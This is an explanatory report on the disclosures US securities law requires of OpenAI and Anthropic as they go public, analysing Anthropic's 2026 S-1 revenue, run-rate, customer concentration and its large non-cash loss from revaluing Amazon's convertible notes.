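# What Going Public Makes OpenAI and Anthropic Disclose About Their Finances

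## The two planned listings and what US law makes a new public company disclose

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Both grew as private companies, and a private company in the United States largely decides for itself how much to tell the public about its finances. To sell shares to the public, however, a company must publish a prospectus, a disclosure document with audited accounts, and investors can sue over errors in it. The first such sale is an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange.

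In August 2026 both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and investors valued it at $852 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Anthropic (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion in May and was valued at $965 billion afterwards. The two rounds add up to the $187 billion then reported. Neither company, however, had published audited accounts. *Anthropic's S-1*, compiled that June by the investor platform Augment, drew on company announcements, investor materials that had reached the press, and a competitor's prospectus that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Augment warned that "None of it is audited".

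### From draft to first trade

Both companies began by submitting a confidential draft of the S-1, the form for filing a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales and public companies. Anthropic (2026) announced its submission on 1 June. A week later, OpenAI said that it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and that a listing might "be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's guide to the offering. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. She added that the money from March let OpenAI choose when to list. In late November, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to list in 2027.

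Anthropic moved faster. It published its S-1 on 26 October, and on 10 November Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each and began its roadshow, the presentations in which managers pitch the shares to investors. The video version Anthropic posted covers its products, research, approach to computing power and financial model. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, on a day when the main US indexes hit seven-month lows. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to 20% of the shares were for small investors.

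Reports of the sum raised range from $68 billion to $119.5 billion, almost entirely because they count different shares. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives the lowest figure and was written before the company had confirmed the larger offering. Anthropic's closing announcement gives the highest. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) and a 2026 report in The Business Times headed *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* give totals in between.

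| Sum | Shares it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $68 billion | The 825 million first planned | Dina |
| $79.4 billion | The 956 million that Anthropic itself sold at pricing | Oreskovic |
| $81.3 billion | All 980 million at pricing, including 24 million from existing holders | The Business Times |
| $93.5 billion | 1.127 billion, after the banks took up an option on 147 million more | Anthropic |
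| $107.3 billion | The 980 million plus a private placement of $26 billion | The Business Times |
| $119.5 billion | The 1.127 billion plus the private placement | Anthropic |

Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought non-voting shares in the private placement at the IPO price. The IPO was the largest on record however it is counted. SpaceX had set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion including its banks' option to buy more shares.

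Anthropic's reported market value depends on which shares are counted. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a value at $83 a share of about $1.1 trillion for existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which adds shares that staff and others could still obtain through options and stock awards. After the first day of trading, The Straits Times put the company at $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave $1.3 trillion at practically the same share price. Dividing by a share price of $97.17 gives about 18 billion shares for the larger figure, which fits the fully diluted count, and 13.4 billion for the smaller, which fits the shares outstanding.

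The fully diluted share count behind the $1.5 trillion valuation is hard to reconstruct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a small-blog post based on the filing's summary, gives 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering as then planned, and 15.9 billion including options and stock awards. The larger count is still about two billion shares short of what $1.5 trillion requires, and the increase in the offering explains only a small part of the gap. Investors in private rounds usually price a company on a fully diluted basis, so $1.5 trillion is the natural figure to compare with May's $965 billion.

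### How the SEC reviews a prospectus

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company from selling shares to the public until its registration statement, here the S-1, takes effect. SEC staff check whether the company has made the disclosures the form requires, not whether the shares are a good buy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The rules described here were in force at the start of 2026, when the SEC had just opened a review of Regulation S-K, which governs most of a prospectus outside the accounts.

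Congress first allowed confidential review in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", broadly newcomers with annual revenue below a limit that later rose to $1.235 billion. SEC staff opened it to all companies in 2017 and expanded it further in 2025. The company submits a draft, the staff send written comments, usually within about a month, and the company revises and resubmits until the staff have no more questions. Outsiders see none of this. Rule 135 limits the company to announcing little more than that it proposes an offering, which is why Anthropic's June notice was only a few sentences long and gave no price or number of shares.

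The company must publicly file its S-1, along with its earlier drafts, at least 15 days before the roadshow, so that readers can see what changed during the SEC's review. Anthropic left exactly 15 days between its public filing and its roadshow, which suggests that the interval still applied in late 2026. The SEC releases its comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI is still at the confidential stage. It does not have to publish anything until 15 days before its own roadshow, and if it dropped the plan, its draft would ordinarily stay private.

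A company can still change its registration statement after filing it publicly. Anthropic's October version left the price and the number of shares blank, and the amendment of 10 November filled them in. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the amendment also added a newer sales figure and a new warning about AI that speeds up AI research. The latest balance sheet must be less than 135 days old when the registration takes effect, so figures to the end of June would have become too old on 12 November. A company aiming for 18 November therefore had to add its third-quarter accounts.

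### What the form requires

The core of the S-1 is the company's accounts, which include three years of audited income and cash-flow statements and two years of audited balance sheets. Emerging growth companies may give two years of each and disclose less about pay. Anthropic did not claim this status on its S-1, and could not have, because its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was well over the limit. In an audit, an independent firm examines the annual statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under US accounting rules. Figures for part of a year need no audit, so the 2026 figures that drew the most attention in Anthropic's filing did not have to be audited. If OpenAI lists after mid-February 2027, it will need audited accounts for 2026, so an auditor will have examined more of its recent growth.

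The accounts come with a section called management's discussion and analysis, where managers explain why revenue and costs changed, where the company will get cash, and what it must pay under contracts it has already signed. They must also describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to change the results. For example, if a lab's managers know that a large customer is leaving or that a supplier is about to raise its prices, they would disclose it here, even if the accounts for past periods look healthy.

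The risk factors section must set out what could harm the investment. The SEC wants these risks to be specific to the company, and it requires those that would apply to any business to go at the end of the section. Courts have found that a company may mislead investors merely by saying that a danger "could" occur when it already has.

The company must report the pay of its chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other highest-paid executives. It must also show who owns and controls it, which in Anthropic's case means explaining five classes of common stock. It must disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a close relative of either, or a holder of more than 5% of a class of voting shares has a material interest. In AI, suppliers often invest in their own customers. A chipmaker or cloud company that holds only non-voting shares can fall outside this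 requirement however large its stake, although other rules may still require disclosure of its contracts.

A company must also describe material lawsuits and any that it knows a government is considering, but it may leave out a damages claim worth less than 10% of its current assets, which are roughly its cash and the assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. That threshold is a small sum for most newly public companies. Anthropic, however, took in about $117.6 billion from the IPO and the placement before fees, and as long as it holds that money in cash or short-term investments, the threshold in its later reports would exceed $11 billion. Accounting rules separately require a note on losses that the company thinks are reasonably possible, so a large claim below the threshold might still appear there.

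Finally, the company must file its material contracts in full as exhibits. Agreements made in the ordinary course of business are exempt, unless the business depends substantially on them. An AI developer rents data centres in the ordinary course of business, but it cannot do without them, so it may have to make those agreements public.

### What a company may leave out

Since 2019, a company has been able to redact terms from a contract it files without asking the SEC first, provided that the terms are not material and that it treats them as confidential. It must mark each redaction, and SEC staff may demand an unredacted copy. Unit prices and discounts are obvious candidates for redaction. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The more a company's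 costs depend on one price, the harder it is to argue that the price is immaterial.

If a single customer brings in 10% or more of a company's revenue, accounting rules require the company to disclose that fact and the amount, but not the customer's name.

Other gaps exist because no item on the form calls for the cost of training a particular model, the profit on a particular product or the results of safety tests. A company has to include such facts in its prospectus only if they are material to something the form does cover, or if omitting them would make another statement misleading. The company's lawyers make that judgement first, and the SEC's staff have limited ability to challenge it because they see the draft but not the company's internal records.

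### Liability for what the prospectus gets wrong

Investors can enforce these rules through Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets people who bought the registered shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact or omitted a material fact that it needed. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and in most cases they need not have read the document. Once they prove the error, the company has almost no defence. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, which is why banks have their own lawyers examine a company's books before a listing. Auditors can be held liable for the statements they audited.

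Damages are measured from the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Suppose Anthropic's shares stood at $60 when a suit began. Someone who had bought at the $83 offering price could claim up to $23 a share, and the same limit would apply to someone who had paid $111.50 at the opening. The defendants can reduce the sum by showing that something other than the error, such as a general fall in AI stocks, caused part of the loss.

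Section 12 of the same Act lets buyers recover from sellers who used a misleading prospectus or misleading oral statements, including what executives tell investors on a roadshow. These protections apply to the public offering. The seven companies in Anthropic's private placement bought unregistered shares, so they would have to rely on their contracts and on general securities fraud law, which would require them to prove that a misstatement was intentional or reckless.

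US law gives companies less protection for forecasts made in an IPO than for those made afterwards. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" for companies that already report to the public. Investors generally cannot sue these companies over a failed prediction if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. Congress expressly excluded statements made in connection with an IPO. The usual reasoning is that a new company has no record of public forecasts against which investors can judge its optimism, and that the temptation to oversell is strongest just before the first sale. Judges may still dismiss a claim over an IPO forecast that came with specific warnings, but this protection is weaker and less certain, so most companies keep revenue forecasts out of the prospectus.

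For a fast-growing AI developer, this leaves out the number that investors most want. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated before Anthropic's public filing that the $965 billion valuation depended on revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. Investors can use the company's accounts to test the margin, but PitchBook's analysts noted that no disclosure can confirm the 2030 revenue.

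### Terms in the accounts

An income statement begins with recognised revenue, the sales that accounting rules let a company count in a given period. A company normally counts sales as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. When it sells through an intermediary, gross revenue is the full price the customer pays, and net revenue is what remains after the intermediary's share. For example, if a cloud store keeps $20 of a $100 sale, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80.

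Revenue minus the costs of running the business is the operating profit or loss. Adjusting that for financing items and tax gives the net profit or loss, which can be very different. AsiaOne reported that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. The net loss included items tied to convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

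Companies also report their own measures. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, and has no standard definition. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, while four times its third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. Adjusted operating income is operating profit without certain costs the company chooses to exclude, such as pay in shares. The SEC permits adjusted figures if the company gives the nearest standard figure at least equal prominence and shows how to get from one to the other. For measures like run-rate revenue, it asks for a clear definition and an explanation of the calculation, and no auditor has to check the result.

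A lab's financial reports cover compute in more than one place. Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services that the lab uses to build and run its models. The lab generally records rented capacity as a cost in the period when it uses it, while equipment it owns goes on the balance sheet and becomes a cost over several years. Purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future goods or services, mostly stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, so readers have to look for them in the notes and in management's discussion. If a contract is non-cancellable, the lab must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

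## What Anthropic counts as revenue and who pays it

Anthropic earns its revenue by charging for the use of Claude. Most businesses pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, while other customers pay for a subscription. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the filing and reports sales of $41 million in 2023 (the first commercial year), $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic recognised $16.286 billion, fourteen times the $1.163 billion of a year earlier. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from usage fees. That leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions.

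### Revenue by quarter

The accounts in Anthropic's October filing stopped at 30 June, and some critics accused the company of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely, since Anthropic had only 26 days after the quarter ended to prepare accounts to the standard an S-1 requires. Anthropic added the third-quarter figures a week after the filing, in an amendment dated 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports unaudited revenue of $16.956 billion for the quarter.

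The table shows seven quarters. The amounts for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtracting the other reported periods from the half-year and full-year totals.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | $0.4 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | $0.6 billion | 76% |
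| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Growth in the third quarter of 2026 fell back to about the rate of late 2025. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the lower rate wasn't just a result of the company's larger size.

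Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported from the amendment that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts. Adding that back would lift the quarter's growth only from 47% to about 52%, and even that may overstate the effect, because lower prices probably encouraged some customers to use more. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to competition, saying that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer quarter. His evidence is users' opinions of the models, not sales data. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the only figure published since, for October, suggests that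 it did.

### How the earlier private figures held up

The accounts make it possible to check the sales figures that Anthropic announced or gave to investors before the filing.

Anthropic's early figures for quarterly revenue were accurate but slightly low. At the start of June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter. By mid-August, the company was showing prospective investors a preliminary figure of "more than $11.5 billion", according to documents described by Fortune (2026). The accounts give $11.555 billion, 6% above the forecast. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave investors a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. The company then recorded about 1% more.

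Run-rate figures are harder to check because they describe a moment, while the accounts cover a quarter. The filing does give a formula, though. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Calculated this way, the run-rate was about $81 billion on 31 October. If usage still made up 80% of sales, that would mean about $5 billion of usage fees in four weeks and $1.35 billion of subscriptions in a month.

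A rough test is to compare each run-rate claim with four times the nearest quarter's revenue. AllMind lists Anthropic's own statements up to May. Anthropic gave the July figure to investors in a regular update rather than announcing it, and Outlook Business relayed Bloomberg's report of it. Ehsan calculated the September figure from the filing.

| Run-rate | Date | Nearest quarter, times four |
|---|---|---|
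| Over $5 billion | Announced 2 September 2025 | $5.5 billion (Q3 2025) |
| About $9 billion | End of 2025 | $8.2 billion (Q4 2025) |
| $14 billion | Announced 12 February 2026 | $18.9 billion (Q1 2026) |
| Over $30 billion | Announced 6 April 2026 | $18.9 billion (Q1) to $46.2 billion (Q2) |
| Over $47 billion | May 2026 | $46.2 billion (Q2 2026) |
| $65 billion | End of July 2026 | $67.8 billion (Q3 2026) |
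| About $71 billion | 30 September 2026 | $67.8 billion (Q3 2026) |

Anthropic's run-rate claims fit its accounts well. The gap is widest in the first quarter of 2026, but the run-rate rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in little over three months, so an average of $18.9 billion is about what one would expect. Anthropic may not have used exactly the same formula for its earlier announcements, but nothing in the recorded revenue suggests that it exaggerated them.

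### Why a correct run-rate can still mislead

Suppose a company sells $1 billion in April, $2 billion in May and $4 billion in June. Multiplying the quarter's sales by four gives $28 billion, and multiplying June's sales by twelve gives $48 billion. Neither figure is what the company has actually sold in a year. The two methods give the same result when sales are level, and the difference between them increases the faster sales grow.

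By Anthropic's own figures, its revenue for the four quarters to 30 September added up to $35.3 billion. That was about half its run-rate on the same day, which was $71 billion.

The run-rate has so far underestimated future revenue. Multiplying the last quarter of 2025 by four gives $8.2 billion, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the next nine months. The same multiplication would overstate future sales if usage fell. It also magnifies temporary surges. An extra $500 million of usage in one four-week period adds $6.5 billion to the run-rate, whether or not usage stays that high. This is a reason for caution about the October figure, because Ehsan calculates that the run-rate rose by about 14% that month, after rising only about 9% in the two months from the end of July.

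Anthropic warns that run-rate revenue is not a forecast or a substitute for recognised revenue, and that holidays can make it swing. It also warns that the figure is based on internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. It writes of its revenue that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

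### Gross and net revenue

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A business that already rents computing from Amazon, for example, can buy Claude there and pay for both on one bill. Amazon keeps a share of the price, and that share counts toward gross revenue but not net revenue.

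Under accounting rules, the figure a company reports depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. Signs of control include being responsible for delivering the service and setting its price. If Anthropic controls it, Anthropic is the "principal" in the sale and reports gross revenue, with the cloud company's share as an expense. If the cloud company controls it, Anthropic reports net revenue, which excludes that share. Gross reporting makes a company look larger and its margin thinner, but doesn't change its profit. For example, if the cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale and serving the customer costs another $60, Anthropic makes $20 under both methods, which is 20% of gross revenue ($100) and 25% of net revenue ($80).

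Anthropic reports revenue gross, including the cloud companies' share of sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic regards itself as the principal and books that share as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

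Two figures in the October filing fit this account. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue, while three marketplaces carried nearly half. If Anthropic counted the marketplaces as customers, the top five would account for at least that much, so it must be counting the businesses that buy through them, as a principal would. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the filing also lists $3.17 billion in expenses for "sales, marketing and partnerships" in the first half of the year. That is large enough to include the cloud companies' share, but the total doesn't show how much they received.

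A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by about 6% to 10%. Third-quarter revenue would then be $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion instead of $17.0 billion. Since nearly half of sales go through the marketplaces, the estimate implies that the cloud companies keep about 12% to 20% of what customers pay there. Anthropic has not announced their share.

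Comparisons with OpenAI need the same correction. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) compared Anthropic's $65 billion with the $40 billion run rate that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had given staff in August. Anthropic's figure would have been about $59 billion to $61 billion on a net basis, reducing its lead from $25 billion to roughly $20 billion. This adjustment is too large if OpenAI also reports some partner sales gross, and outsiders can't adjust OpenAI's figure instead without knowing how much it sells through partners. Anthropic was still ahead by the middle of 2026 under any plausible adjustment.

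If the SEC's staff asked Anthropic about its method, the company's reasons should become public with the SEC's comment letters. The staff would have good reason to ask, because the choice of method affects nearly half of the company's sales.

### How much depends on a few customers

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for 25% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the nine months to 30 September. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. If one of them left, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue on average, and more if it were the largest. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in a quarter, so it could absorb that loss, but the loss would matter much more once growth had slowed.

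Anthropic also has many customers beyond its five largest, and their number grew quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. Because these thresholds give only the minimum for each customer, the counts are little guide to how much revenue came from each group. If every customer had paid only the minimum for its group, all 11,900 together would have paid about $5 billion, far less than the top five alone.

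Existing customers account for much of the growth. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago, including customers who have since left. At 100%, increased spending by some customers offsets reduced or lost spending by others. Anthropic reports about 900%, so for every $100 the group spent a year ago, it now spends about $900. In June, PitchBook, which had no access to the accounts, had "conservatively" estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. If the 900% held for the whole business and for the third quarter, customers from a year earlier would have supplied about $12.4 billion of that quarter's $17.0 billion in revenue.

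A number this high mostly reflects how little these customers spent in 2025. A company that ran a $20,000 trial and then gave Claude to all its programmers could reach 900% once, but it could hardly do so again the next year. Retention will fall even if no customers leave, and it will be more useful to see how far it falls among those who already spend a lot.

Anthropic also depends on the marketplaces that sell Claude. Amazon can't take away a customer who buys through it, but it can change the terms on which it sells Claude or promote a competing model to that customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic for users and supply much of its computing power. A dispute with one of them could therefore affect thousands of customers at once, a risk that the top five customers' share of revenue does not measure.

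### How easily customers can leave

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. A customer that pays by usage can also send some of its work to a rival's model without canceling, and Anthropic's revenue falls that day. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, customers are already shifting as soon as another company's model looks better.

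The accounts include one measure of how much customers have promised to buy, called "remaining performance obligations". These are sales under signed contracts that the company has yet to deliver and count as revenue. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of them, which is less than it sold in the second quarter alone and less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. The figure may understate what customers have committed to buy, since accounting rules let companies leave out contracts of a year or less and some future usage fees. Even so, it is small compared with the revenue that investors expect.

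Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering large customers cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make revenue steadier but reduce revenue per token, so they may account for part of the $600 million lost to lower prices and discounts. Anthropic has reason to accept this tradeoff because its own long-term contracts require it to pay for computing power even if demand falls.

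### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The October filing gave the percentage but left third-quarter revenue blank, so readers could not calculate the dollar amount until the amendment.

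The range can overstate revenue from dangerous misuse. The published estimate combines violations of usage policies, which forbid harmful uses such as cyberattacks, with violations of commercial terms, which also cover ordinary business matters such as reselling access without permission. It also counts revenue from customers who broke a rule, not just revenue from the uses that broke it. Everything a firm pays could in principle count because of one serious offender among thousands of employees. But the estimate leaves out customers whose violations Anthropic never noticed.

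Anthropic's first filing warned that tighter restrictions on the customers it flagged could slow revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the amended filing kept the same 5% to 7% estimate. The run-rate can also include revenue from these customers. If the same share applied to October's $81 billion run-rate, about $4 billion to $6 billion of it would come from customers that Anthropic might later restrict or cut off.

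Outsiders can now roughly estimate how much revenue enforcement could cost Anthropic. Losing all of this revenue at once would cost the company more than losing an average top-five customer, so its managers have a financial reason to enforce slowly. Changes in the estimate are also hard to interpret, because a lower figure next year could mean that customers are behaving better or that Anthropic is catching fewer violators.

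### What the revenue figures combine

Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay, into usage and subscriptions, rather than by product or model. Accounting rules require a company to split revenue in a way that shows what affects it, but largely let it choose the categories. Anthropic's choice is reasonable, since usage revenue can fall faster than subscription revenue. But this split doesn't show how much Anthropic earns from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, compared with the chatbot or the models that other companies build into their own software.

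Claude Code had passed a run-rate of $2.5 billion by February, about 18% of the $14 billion total run-rate that Anthropic announced that month. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of growth. Total revenue has since multiplied, and Claude Code's share could now be much higher or lower. If it has risen, Anthropic depends more on programmers, who can compare rival tools on the same task and switch.

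Revenue by model would help explain Anthropic's price cuts. The company gives a single figure of $600 million for cheaper new models and contractual discounts together, so readers cannot tell whether competition is pushing down its list prices or its largest customers are bargaining harder. It also gives a single figure for retention, 900%. PitchBook had planned to lower its rating of Anthropic's revenue if retention excluding Google and Amazon fell below 120%, but it cannot check that from the combined figure.

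## Why Anthropic reported a half-year loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the six months to 30 June 2026, about five times its revenue for the period. Nolan calls it one of the largest half-year losses that any company has recorded. Less than 1% of the loss came from running the business. Almost all the rest came from how accounting rules treat certain debts and investment agreements, and cost Anthropic no cash.

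The largest item is a $72.4 billion charge, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes to non-cash changes in fair value. It relates mainly to convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. 董 reports in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊* that the same line of the accounts also covers derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price) and agreements under which investors pay now for shares they will receive later. So the notes may account for somewhat less than the full $72.4 billion.

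That charge and the $693 million operating loss leave about $7.6 billion of the net loss unexplained. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, identifies an "other expense" of $8.8 billion from valuing Anthropic's note purchase agreements. Franzen found a similar sum, $8.72 billion, in the cash-flow statement. If such an agreement lets an investor pay $100 for something now worth $150, the company has given away $50 of value and may have to record an expense even before the investor buys. Because the $8.8 billion expense exceeds the remaining loss, Anthropic must also have had about $1.2 billion of other income, most likely interest on its cash.

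| Part of the half-year result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion |
| Other expense, from note purchase agreements | $8.8 billion |
| Other income (by subtraction) | About −$1.2 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

Removing only the $72.4 billion charge leaves a loss of about $8.4 billion. Parekh reports that The Information, a technology news site, compared that figure with $7.7 billion for all of 2025. The full net loss that year was $41.97 billion, according to IANS. The comparison makes the business look as if it is getting worse, but the $8.4 billion still includes the other non-cash expense. Without either charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about half a billion dollars.

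### How a higher valuation produces a loss

Suppose an investor lends a start-up $100 on a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. The start-up records a debt of $100. A year later, new investors pay $25 a share, so the note converts into shares worth $250 and would sell for about that much. If the start-up carries the note at fair value, meaning the price it would fetch in a sale, it must raise the recorded debt to $250 and count the extra $150 as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

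When the holder converts, the start-up issues ten new shares and the $250 debt disappears. Its other shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, but the terms of the note fixed the size of that reduction from the start. If they hold 90 shares, they end up with 90% of the company whether a share is worth $10 or $25. If the investor had bought ten shares for $100 instead, it would have made the same gain, and the start-up would have reported no loss.

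Anthropic's notes follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Adding it Up*, a newsletter that compares company filings, finds that Amazon holds all the notes still outstanding (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon lent the money in instalments from 2023. The notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into about 1.84 billion shares, or roughly $3.37 a share. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its notes at $42.2 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. By 30 June, after the round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Amazon valued them at $97.9 billion. The value of the notes had grown about 2.3-fold, while Anthropic's valuation had grown about 2.5-fold.

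While Anthropic had no public share price, the size of the charge depended on judgement. On 30 September, Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. The $15.7 billion gap is more than twenty times Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year. Cape Fear Advisors expects some difference, because the fair value of a debt reflects the borrower's own credit, but considers the size of this one unexplained.

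FAZ's *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet*, a more sceptical German newspaper article, links these entries to the vast sums with which large technology companies finance one another. Amazon lends to Anthropic, owns shares in it and supplies it, which is a good reason to look closely at the dealings between the two companies. But the revaluation charge is a poor measure of those dealings, because it would be just as large if the lender sold Anthropic nothing.

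### What happened to the notes at the listing

Only about 16% of Amazon's claim turned into shares when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that notes covering 293 million shares converted at the offering, while notes covering the other 1.55 billion became "rollover notes". These did not convert because a cap stops Amazon from converting notes that would take its stake above 12% of Anthropic, measured on a share count that includes some shares not yet issued. Amazon could have waived the cap but chose not to.

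The rollover notes can convert at the end of each quarter as room opens under the cap, and Anthropic must repay any remaining notes in cash when they mature. The notes convert into Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them, according to the cover of Anthropic's S-1. These shares generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Before the final terms came out, Mowshowitz called the notes "already de facto converted". That describes the economics fairly, since Amazon is entitled to a fixed number of shares worth far more than it lent. But most of the notes are still debt in Anthropic's accounts, and the company must revalue them every quarter, now using its public share price.

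Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds roughly $1.5 billion to Anthropic's reported loss. Anthropic's September valuation equals $70.91 a share, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17. If they ended the year at that price, the rollover notes alone would produce a charge of about $41 billion in the fourth quarter. If they ended the year below $70.91, Anthropic would record a gain, and the fall in its share price could lead it to report a net profit.

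### The quarterly path towards an operating profit

The operating result excludes the notes. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. A year earlier, it had an operating loss of $2.14 billion on revenue of less than $1.2 billion, a loss of almost $2 for every dollar of revenue.

Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, which Parekh notes was the first in the six quarters covered by the original filing. Since the half-year ended in a loss of $693 million, Anthropic must have lost $1,667 million in the first quarter.

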